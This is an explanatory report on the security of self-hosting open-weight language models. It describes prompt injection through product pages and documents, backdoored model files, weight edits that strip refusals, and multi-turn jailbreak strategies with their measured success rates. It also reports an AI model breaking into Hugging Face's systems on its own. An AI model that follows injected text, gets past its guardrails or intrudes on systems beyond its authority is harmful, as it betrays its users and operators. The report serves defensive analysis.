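# Security risks of deploying open-weight language models in production

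## How a self-hosted model serves users and who can attack it

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4. Customers can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Organisations choose open weights partly for independence. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that nobody can withdraw a model that already runs on the user's hardware, whereas US export controls temporarily restricted access to two of Anthropic's closed models.

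An organisation that serves an open-weight model to users from infrastructure it controls (the operator) takes on security work that a closed model's provider would otherwise do. A user can write prompts that get past the model's guardrails, the training and filters meant to stop unwanted output or action. Someone can extract private data from the model. An attacker can take over its tools by placing hostile text in a document, and a model with tools can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved. Researchers and vendors disagree about whether open weights make these failures more likely, and much of the disagreement depends on who can access which part of the system.

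### One request, from message to reply

Take an invented online retailer that runs a support assistant on its own servers. The retailer downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further, on past support tickets. The assistant can look up customer records, issue refunds and send email. Models that an ordinary company can host were already passable at this kind of work in August 2025, when OpenAI, whose main business is selling access to closed models, released two open-weight ones. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card and scored 67.8% on the retail part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks with tools. (About a third of the tasks went wrong, then, with nobody attacking anything.)

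When a customer asks a retailer to refund a kettle that arrived cracked, the message goes first to the retailer's web application, which checks the login and passes the text to the software that runs the model. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han et al., 2025) divides that software into layers. Inference engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp do the computation, serving frameworks such as Ollama handle hosting and route requests, and user interfaces sit on top. Each layer is a separate program with its own settings and bugs.

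Before the model runs, the application assembles its input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions to be polite, never refund more than the order cost, and never discuss other customers. The application then adds descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, and the results of a search of the retailer's documents, in this case perhaps the returns policy and the kettle's product page. Engineers call that search step retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the retailer change the information the assistant can use without retraining the model.

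The chat template then turns the whole bundle into one string. It is a fixed format in which special tokens, reserved symbols that ordinary text should not contain, mark where each message begins and who wrote it. The gpt-oss template also ranks messages, with system messages highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages, and then tool results. OpenAI trained the models to follow the higher-ranked message when two conflict. A hosted service handles its template internally, but a self-hosting operator is responsible for applying it correctly. The operator also has to keep the models' raw reasoning away from customers, because OpenAI left that text unrestricted and warns that it can include language its safety policies would not allow.

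Nothing in the software enforces the ranking, though. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of these applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Databases have a reliable way to keep commands and data apart. Special tokens were meant to do the same for language models, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they can. The researchers wrapped identical neutral text in each of five role tags and used the results to measure how a model internally represents who is speaking. When the tag and the writing style pointed to different speakers, the model's internal representation followed the style. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted the finding that rewording injected text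 to look less like the role it imitated cut average attack success from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would take the two versions to mean the same thing.

OpenAI's own tests also show that models don't always follow the system message when a user pushes against it. In one test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and the user tries to make it say the phrase anyway. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%. A retailer that writes "never refund more than the order cost" in its system prompt therefore can't rely on the model to obey, and should enforce the limit in the code that pays refunds.

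The model now generates text one token at a time. In the cracked kettle example, it first produces a tool call, a short structured passage that names a function, such as the order lookup, and supplies the order number. The model cannot reach the database itself, so a program around it parses the call, runs the lookup with the retailer's credentials and appends the result to the string. The model then runs again on the longer string and may produce a call that issues the refund, another that sends a confirmation, and then the reply that the customer sees. A model that calls tools in a loop like this is called an agent. It can access whatever those credentials allow, so if the lookup function can fetch any customer's record, anyone whose text steers the model can fetch those records too.

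### What the operator has to supply

Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models in October 2026. Both have a commercial interest in the subject, since Microsoft sells security software and hosted AI services and NVIDIA sells the chips that these models run on, but their description of the division of labour is hard to dispute. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports their view that closed models frequently come with the provider's guardrails and monitoring, while open-weight models often arrive as bare files. OpenAI similarly warns its customers that some will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections behind its hosted service.

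| Control | Closed model, hosted | Open-weight model, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on input and output | The provider often runs them around the model | The operator installs a guard model (a separate screening classifier) or another filter, or goes without |
| Abuse monitoring | The provider can watch traffic for signs of attack | The operator has to log its own traffic and have someone look at it |
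| Bans | The provider can suspend an account | The operator has to tie requests to accounts and close them |
| Limits on queries | The provider caps request rates and can hide technical detail such as token probabilities | The operator sets the caps and decides what the server returns |
| Network protection | The provider guards the model server | The operator sets up firewall, authentication and access control |
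| Repairs to the model | The provider changes the model behind the service | The operator finds a better version, installs it and tests it again |
| Legal cover | The contract may include indemnities | There may be none |

Most of the technical entries are routine for a competent IT department. The review *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists much the same network controls for models on a company's own premises and adds a virtual private network. The legal entry is easier to overlook. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that self-hosted deployments may lack a provider's indemnity for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output, or for copyright problems.

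Repairing the model is the hard part. When someone finds a hole in ordinary software, the maintainers usually change a few lines and deliver the fix through an update channel. Zingg and colleagues argue that language models lack both an easy fix and a way to deliver it. Light repairs such as further fine-tuning are unreliable and sometimes only make the fault harder to detect, while retraining from scratch costs too much to repeat for every discovery. No established mechanism pushes a new version to the people who run the old one. The retailer has an additional difficulty because it fine-tuned its copy on support tickets. A new release from the original developer would not include that training, so the retailer would have to fine-tune and test again. Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn, in Markovic's account, that fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while it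 performs its tasks as well as before. The retailer's current copy may therefore already have weaker protections, and the retailer would not notice if it tested only the quality of the answers.

Using a closed model has risks too. As Zingg and colleagues also note, the customer has to trust that the provider serves the model it advertises and that the next update will not change behaviour the customer relies on. The retailer's self-hosted copy changes only when someone on the retailer's side changes it. Under either arrangement, the retailer would own a good part of the request path, namely the system prompt, the document search, the refund function and the permissions behind it, so renting a closed model would not have capped refunds.

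### Four attackers

The user is the most obvious attacker. Anyone with a customer account can send the model any text and read its reply, a capability that NIST calls query access. A dishonest customer might use it to try to get a refund that the policy forbids, another customer's address, the system prompt, or passages from the old tickets. If the retailer exposes the server's settings, the customer can also change how the model picks its words. A less visible attack exploits the cache in which a shared server's inference engine keeps intermediate results to save work. Hou and colleagues cite a case in which one user reconstructed other users' prompts from how the cache behaved.

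An attacker can target the model through a document it reads, without opening a chat window. Suppliers write product pages, strangers email the support address, and buyers leave reviews, and a search may put any of this text in front of the model while it serves someone else. NIST calls this capability resource control and observes that the person harmed is often the ordinary user. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor who hides instructions on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive product. In the retailer's case, the text might try to make the assistant email a customer's record to an outside address. The attacker usually cannot see how the model responds, because they receive output only if the attack itself sends something back.

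Another possible attacker is whoever supplied or altered the model file. This attacker acts before the first customer arrives and may never contact the retailer again. They may plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a certain phrase, is present. The backdoor could come from the original developer, a rogue employee there, someone who reposted a doctored copy under a trusted name, or an outsider who planted text on websites from which developers collect training data. An attacker can also use the file to attack the software that loads it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of locally run models, includes an adversary who supplies a malformed model file to an otherwise sound inference engine. The retailer's own fine-tuning adds a smaller opening, since customers wrote half of every ticket used for training.

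An intruder on the network can bypass the chat application and send requests directly to the model server. What the intruder can do there depends on the server. According to *OllamaDrama* (2026), the programming interface of Ollama, a popular serving framework, can list the installed models, show their prompt templates, run them, and copy, create or delete them. An intruder who reaches such an interface without a password bypasses every check in the web application, and one who replaces the model gains the powers of a malicious supplier. Hou and colleagues found 320,102 services open to the public internet in April 2025, including 155,423 running Ollama, although the total also includes general programming tools such as Jupyter notebooks. An intruder with access to the machine itself has further options. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* considers an unprivileged program running under the same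 user account, which may find the text of prompts left in memory or on disk.

One person can play several of these roles. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an adversary who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting actions to gain more access.

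The difference between the user and the document author also separates jailbreaks from prompt injections, two terms that Willison (2024) complained people often confuse. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets the model to produce what its guardrails should prevent, such as an abusive rant or a refund that the policy rules out. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier's product page might make the assistant send email that nobody asked for, in which case the customer in the chat is not the attacker. Usage varies, however. NIST speaks of direct prompt injection when the user overrides the application's instructions, and OpenAI's "access granted" test, in which the user is the attacker, is labelled "prompt injection hijacking". A published injection rate may therefore measure what others would call jailbreaks.

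### The running service and the attacker's own copy

All four attackers want something from the retailer's system, but open weights also let people modify a model without access to that system. Anyone can download the same base model and edit it at home, for instance by abliteration, which alters the weights to remove the tendency to refuse. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that changes to weights are a threat only for open-weight models, since outsiders cannot reach a closed model's weights. Editing a downloaded copy does not affect the retailer's server. People who download a model to misuse it themselves, for example to write malware, are a problem for developers and governments, and an operator can do nothing about them.

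Some well-known statements about open models apply to only one of these two situations. Zingg and colleagues write that output filtering "cannot be enforced for local deployments", which is true for the developer, who cannot control what people run at home. The retailer, however, can enforce a filter on its own server, because customers see only what the server sends them.

An attacker can learn about a self-hosted model by studying a public copy of its base model. An attacker with white-box access can read a model's parameters and internal activity, while one with black-box access sees only its replies. NIST calls everything in between grey-box access. A customer attacking a closed model has black-box access, but one attacking the retailer's model has grey-box access if they guess or learn which base model it uses. They can then download that base model and study it in full, though they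 still lack the fine-tuned weights, the system prompt and the details of the tools. How much this helps depends on how closely the retailer's version still resembles the public one.

### Success rates and repeated tries

Researchers usually measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a script or another model, and the definition of success varies with the attack, so two rates are comparable only if their judges are comparable. For malicious tool servers, *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) counts the trials in which the server achieves its intended effect, such as leaking data, without the model or the surrounding application intervening. A jailbreak study may count any reply that a grading model finds unsafe, whether or not the reply is useful.

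A low rate per attempt can also mislead, because attackers try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each independent jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. The 2% figure is about what OpenAI measured for known jailbreaks against its larger open-weight model in that model's weakest category.

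Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. An attacker who reads each reply and adjusts the next message does better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises with each adjustment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list this adaptive adversary separately from the ordinary user for that reason, and NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find. But a published *p* is an average over many different requests. If 2 requests in 100 always get through and the other 98 never do, the average is again 2%, but someone who repeats a single request a hundred times still has only a 2% chance of having picked one that works. Most models probably fall between this extreme and the independence that the formula assumes.

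The operator can influence how many attempts an attacker gets. A customer who needs fifty tries to get a forbidden refund leaves fifty unusual conversations in the log, and a retailer that monitors its log can close the account after five. A document author's attempts are harder to limit because other people trigger them. A poisoned product page gets a new attempt every time a customer asks about that product.

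## Three views on whether open weights make a deployment less secure

People who work on AI security disagree about whether choosing an open-weight model adds risk for the operator. Some think it does, because the provider's safeguards disappear and many operators cannot replace them. Others think the risk depends much more on how a company deploys a model than on who holds the weights. Still others stress that hosted services have their own risks, which a company avoids by running the model itself. It is possible to hold more than one of these views. Cisco, which sells network and AI security products, warned about open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) and signed an open letter in their defence the following summer.

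### Who runs open-weight models

Nobody has a reliable count of the companies involved, because downloading a model leaves no sales record. The usual substitute is download figures from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads there over the past year and American models 36.5%, according to siliconsandstudio's newsletter *The Model You Downloaded*. The newsletter also notes that downloads aren't deployments. One engineer can download a dozen models in an afternoon and deploy none of them. Alibaba's Qwen models were already the largest family on the site in March 2026, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026).

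Another measure is usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many different models. The three most used models there in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. OpenRouter's customers reach the models over the internet, so this ranking measures the popularity of Chinese models, not how many companies host their own.

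On 20 November 2026 two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China, released a joint report on their investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that does much the same job as the invented retailer's, but on a far larger scale, handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

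DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not have shown their use of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, so Cursor's customers could have depended on a Chinese model without knowing it.

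### Open weights take away the provider's safeguards

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, published on 1 October 2026, presented a general audience with the case that open weights raise the risk. Vulnerability to manipulation is a property of the model, which researchers can measure by running the same attacks against open and closed models. Oversight depends on the people running the deployment, and if no provider monitors the traffic, it goes unmonitored unless the operator does so.

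The second claim can support the argument on its own. Even if an open-weight model resisted manipulation exactly as well as a closed one, an operator who installed it without filters or monitoring would have only one line of defence, while a hosted provider might have several.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic uses automated systems to screen queries to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons risks, and it can shut down accounts. A downloaded model has neither protection. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, similarly connects the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models with the limits of developer-controlled safeguards.

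This matters to an operator only if it doesn't add the missing safeguards itself. The retailer could install a guard model, log its traffic and close abusive accounts. Those who think open weights raise the risk doubt that most companies will take such steps. Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that organisations adopt these models for lower costs, data privacy and control, and that many leave the accompanying risks unaddressed. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, is harsher, saying in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

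There is some economic logic to this. A company that chose a model because it was cheap may also be reluctant to pay someone to read the logs. Cisco's researchers put their own conclusion in conditional form: open-weight models pose tangible operational risks "when deployed without layered security controls". (They also recommend professional AI security products, which Cisco sells.)

The House chairmen add an argument about dependence. In their foreword to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove than radios on a cell tower, because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and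 the buyer of that product may never learn where the model came from. DoorDash told them that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses.

Their report also cites an assessment by NIST and an American AI developer of the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Removing the model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. An operator who downloads a modified copy from a third party could receive a model with its safeguards removed in this way. The chairmen also cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that tests a coding model on ordinary tasks would probably not notice this.

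However, much of the chairmen's case is about China, and openness matters to it mainly as the way Chinese models spread. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees investigated the models' origin, their training data and whether their developers had copied American systems. In their South Korean example, which concerns misuse, an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker could download DeepSeek's model regardless of which models the banks used.

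The chairmen's remedies fit this reading, since they want more open-weight models, as long as Americans make them. Their 12 recommendations include a national effort to build such models, supported by federal computing resources. The chairmen would bar federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese models, with a few exemptions, and bar operators of critical infrastructure from using them in their riskiest functions. They also propose systematic evaluations of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The last two would probably help an operator most directly, because a buyer of Composer 2 could have used them to look up its base model.

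### The deployment sets the risk

Microsoft and NVIDIA concede in their joint paper of October 2026, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, that safeguards run by a provider are "no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights. But they argue, in a passage that Markovic quotes, that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". They say the risk depends on the model, what a company uses it for, and the safeguards around it. Scovetta (2026), who manages security assurance at Microsoft, writes in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* that open and closed models can share many underlying risks, but "how those risks materialize depends on the deployment".

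Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in both an assistant and a summariser. The assistant talks directly to guests and hosts, any of whom may try to manipulate it. The summariser only reads text that customers wrote, so an attacker would find it harder to experiment on. If either system could also issue refunds, its mistakes would cost money. A security team would have to treat the two systems differently even if they ran on identical weights, and it would face most of the same choices if Airbnb rented a closed model for both.

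The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper sorts the risks into five categories and divides these into 30 narrower types. Applied to the invented retailer, the five categories might look like this:

| Category in the paper | What might go wrong at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A hostile product page makes the assistant email records to a stranger |
| Data protection | A customer gets the assistant to reveal someone else's address |
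| Content | The assistant writes an abusive reply, and the customer posts it online |
| Human and AI interaction | A customer relies on a confident but wrong answer about a warranty |
| Bias | The assistant treats similar refund requests differently depending on the customer's name |

A closed model could also fail in all of these ways. The list is broader than security in the usual sense, since the retailer's assistant could misstate a warranty without any attack.

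Under Microsoft and NVIDIA's approach, an operator decides what the model is for, works out what could go wrong in that use, and collects evidence about whether the controls are adequate. NVIDIA has since released tools for parts of this process. Its Model Risk Bench combines shared definitions of risk, evaluation methods, and further training aimed at specific weaknesses, according to IT之家's *助力AI管控：英伟达推出Model Risk Bench模型风险评估套件* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company chooses a model, tests it, trains it to correct the weaknesses the tests found, and tests it again. Cisco contributed models and tools for securing code, checking tool calls, protecting personal information, and tracing a model's origin.

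Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, is working with NVIDIA on monitors meant to detect harmful intent in a model's internal activity. Operators of open-weight models can run such monitors because they have the weights. Customers of a hosted model normally get only its output, so they would have to rely on the provider to monitor its internal activity.

Extra training matters most where outside help is impossible. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes a hypothetical analyst at a defence agency who runs an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst first asks for a summary of public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, framing the request as a training exercise. No hosted filter can screen the second request. Scale, which sells this kind of training, used it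 to make NVIDIA's Nemotron models safer in four of the areas that the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper covers. An operator might use such training to compensate for a missing provider, but would then depend heavily on getting it right.

A similar argument accompanied the launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology and security organisations that NVIDIA assembled in July 2026. Saran (2026) writes in *Nvidia pushes ahead with security alliance for AI openness* that the alliance aims to promote open, secure AI that improves cyber defences. Tarre (2026) reports in *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls* that many security specialists now see the main weaknesses in how companies deploy and control AI systems, especially in access, logging and containment. These are old concerns in computer security, and operators can act on them without a theory of language models.

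Someone who thinks open weights raise the risk could accept nearly all of this and still disagree with the conclusion. If companies that run open-weight models tend to have weaker controls, such deployments will be less secure on average, even if openness causes none of the difference directly. That average would matter to a legislator or an insurer, but the retailer needs to know what would happen if its own staff ran this particular model on its own budget. A company could reasonably ignore the average if it has a good security team, but probably should not otherwise.

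### Self-hosting removes risks that hosted services carry

Supporters of self-hosting argue first that it protects data. The retailer's requests to a hosted model might include the customer's order history and the whole conversation, which the provider could keep, lose in a breach or have to surrender to a court. If the retailer runs the model on its own machines, the provider never receives that data. SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026) reports that companies have begun to reconsider whether to hand proprietary data to closed models, and also lists savings and control among the attractions of open weights.

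Even the House chairmen accept part of this argument. They write that a company which hosts a Chinese model on American soil is much less likely to send its users' data straight to China. One project in the Chinese military procurement records they examined called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet, which an ordinary hosted service cannot do.

How much an operator gains depends on whose machines it uses. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs its Qwen models on a US-based service provider's infrastructure, so another company still has custody of the hardware. Renting servers usually gives the customer more control over its data than sending prompts to a model developer, but the data stays on the company's premises only if the model runs there too.

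Supporters also point to continuity. Security specialists traditionally treat availability, meaning that a system works when its users need it, as part of security, alongside secrecy and integrity. US export controls kept Anthropic's two most advanced models offline from 12 June to 1 July 2026, so businesses that had built products on them had to find substitutes. China may do something similar, since Reuters has reported that regulators there were considering limits on foreign use of the country's best models. As siliconsandstudio points out, model availability has become a political matter in both countries.

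A copy already on the retailer's server keeps working through such episodes, but this protection doesn't extend to later versions. A developer can stop releasing new versions or change their terms, and the House chairmen note that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If a version that fixes a security problem comes under such terms, the retailer may keep its existing copy but have no fix for it.

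The most vivid example for this side comes from Hugging Face in July 2026. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reports that a model OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems on its own. The responders had about 17,000 attack events to analyse. They tried hosted models first, but their guardrails blocked the exploit code and attack commands in the logs. According to AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?*, the team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, locally. It processed the material without refusing, and no attacker data or credentials had to leave Hugging Face's environment. AvePoint sells data security software and Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so both have reasons to favour this account.

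The refusals are understandable because an exploit looks the same in a defender's log as in an attacker's notes, and a guardrail that checks only text can't easily tell the two apart. A provider could exempt incident responders it had vetted in advance, but a company in the middle of a breach needs an answer that day. The same incident also supports the concern about open weights. The responders valued GLM-5.2 because it would work with attack code without refusing, and it would do the same for anyone else who downloaded it.

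### The July 2026 dispute was about public policy

Open-weight models became a political issue in the same month as the Hugging Face breach, though for largely separate reasons. On 24 July, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" in his first post on X. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Another signatory argued in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* that the people who depend on AI need to be able to understand and secure what they are running.

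MIT Technology Review presented the wider dispute as between Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to the model that Hugging Face's responders had used, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Supporters of openness replied with arguments about concentrated power as well as security. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, for instance, thinks the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. But neither side wanted an outright ban, judging by SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

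Most of this debate concerns what developers should publish and what strangers might do with it. The retailer has already downloaded its model and needs to know whether a customer can persuade the assistant to give a refund. Who signed the July letter doesn't affect the answer. Policy could still affect operators indirectly, by changing which models and updates they can get. Reuters reported that in November the Trump administration was also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

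The dispute helps explain who takes which position. Microsoft and NVIDIA signed the letter against restrictions less than three months before they published their paper on deployment risk. Given their commercial interest, a reader might want evidence from people with less at stake, though that interest doesn't make the paper wrong.

### Questions that divide the views

Several of the disagreements come down to things that researchers can measure or that operators can check.

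1. Are open-weight models easier to jailbreak than closed ones? A fair test has to separate the model from the filters around it. Otherwise it may compare a bare model with a complete service and show only that filters help.

2. What does an attacker gain from having a copy of the weights? If someone can perfect an attack at home and then use it on the retailer's server, openness adds a risk of its own, however carefully the retailer deploys the model. If fine-tuning and a different system prompt spoil most such attacks, the added risk is small.

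3. What data can someone extract from a deployed model? Self-hosting keeps prompts away from a provider, but the retailer's customers can still question a model that it trained on old support tickets.

4. How likely is an operator to load a tampered file or leave its server exposed? A customer of a hosted service does neither of these jobs. Checks such as cryptographic signatures on model files help only if developers sign the files and operators verify them.

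5. Does openness make an agent easier to hijack through the documents it reads? If open and closed models fall for the same hostile text about equally often, then the agent's permissions matter more than its weights, as Microsoft and NVIDIA's position would suggest.

6. Do agents exceed their authority more often when they run on open-weight models? The model that broke into Hugging Face came from a developer of closed models, so openness was evidently not necessary for that failure.

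7. Can an operator's own controls make up for the provider's missing ones, and at what cost? A yes would support Microsoft and NVIDIA only in part, because Maor and Montgomery doubt that companies will pay for controls even when good ones exist.

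## Are open-weight models easier to jailbreak than closed ones?

In published tests, the models that resist jailbreaks best are mostly closed. But some closed models do very badly, some open-weight models do well, and results for the same model often differ between tests. The comparison is simplest when the user can only type messages and read the replies, like a customer in the retailer's chat window. That user can't see the weights, rewrite the system prompt or plant text in a document the model will read.

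For such a user, publication of the weights makes no direct difference. A model with the same weights, settings and filters responds to a message in the same way whether or not strangers can download it. If open-weight models are easier to jailbreak, the cause must lie elsewhere: in how their developers trained them, in some other property such as size, or in the lack of filters around them. (An attacker who also practises on a downloaded copy is a separate case.)

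### How developers train refusals and why long conversations weaken them

After its initial training, a language model predicts how a text continues, and it will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it to refuse by pairing harmful requests with replies that decline and adjusting the weights until such replies become likely. Many then have the model write several replies to the same request, use a grader to score them, and adjust the weights again to favor the replies that scored well. The finished model has a strong tendency to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones it was trained on. It does not check each reply against a fixed rule, so it may answer a harmful request that looks different enough.

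Some newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models, also reason about a safety policy before they reply. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, of the University of Chicago's XLab, spent about 15 hours attacking the smaller gpt-oss model and judged it "exceptionally robust to black-box jailbreaks". The model's reasoning often mentioned its "policy" when an attack failed, and sometimes contained a policy the model had made up when an attack succeeded.

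A long conversation helps the attacker. The model chooses each word based on everything written so far, including its own replies, so after eight helpful messages, a ninth is the natural continuation. No single message has to resemble the requests the model was trained to refuse, and the attacker can adjust after each reply. *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Cisco's November 2025 study, tested five strategies that exploit long conversations. The averages below are simple means over the study's eight open-weight models.

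| Strategy | What the attacker does over the conversation | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental escalation, or Crescendo | Starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps | 63.7% |
| Decomposition and reassembly | Asks for innocent-looking pieces separately and then has them combined | 65.4% |
| Role-play | Gives the model a character for whom the forbidden reply would be normal | 61.7% |
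| Contextual ambiguity | Keeps the purpose vague, so that an innocent reading stays available | 65.7% |
| Refusal reframing | Answers each refusal by presenting the request in a different light | 65.1% |

The jailbreak strategies were about equally effective on average, but models varied widely in their resistance. Within every strategy, at least 56 percentage points separated the most resistant model from the least resistant one. Operators therefore gain much more from choosing a model carefully than from defending against any one strategy.

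### Cisco's study of eight open-weight models

Cisco sent each model 1,024 single prompts, drawn at random from its own database, and then ran conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns. The average success rate was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for conversations. The success rate for conversations ranged from 25.86% against Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% against Mistral Large 2.

Cisco reads this jump as evidence that models can't maintain their defences over a long dialogue. But a conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If ten independent prompts each have a 13.11% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.1311)^10, or about 75%, which is higher than the average Cisco measured in conversations. The third column of the table shows the same calculation for each model.

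| Model | One prompt | Ten independent tries, calculated | Conversation, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 84% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 74% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 86% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 48% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 54% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 48% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 81% | 25.86% |

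For seven of the eight models, the calculated figure is within 12 points of the measured one. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the single prompts and the conversations pursued different goals, and an average success rate does not separate easy requests from hard ones. Still, a patient attacker with a list of single prompts might have done about as well against most of these models as Cisco's adaptive attacker did.

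Gemma 3 1B is the exception. Cisco credits Google's emphasis on safety training, but single-prompt attacks succeeded against the model more often than average, which is odd if its training was unusually careful. It is also by far the smallest model in the study, with about a billion parameters, so it may be too weak to follow a complicated conversation long enough to produce harmful output. Cisco's data fit either explanation.

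The conversational figures also deserve some caution because GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. A weak judge can count a vague, useless reply as a success or miss a disguised harmful one, and Cisco acknowledges that its results may contain both kinds of error. The sample size is unclear too. Cisco reports 499 conversations "across all models", but its 96 harmful goals and five strategies make 480 pairings for each model, so 499 is probably the number per model. If it is the total, each model faced only about 62 conversations, or about a dozen per strategy.

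### Cisco's study of 15 closed models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, repeated the exercise for Cisco on closed models, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The success rate of the multi-turn attacks varied even more than it had for the open-weight models, from 7.89% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. It was between 11% and 17% for five Claude models, 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

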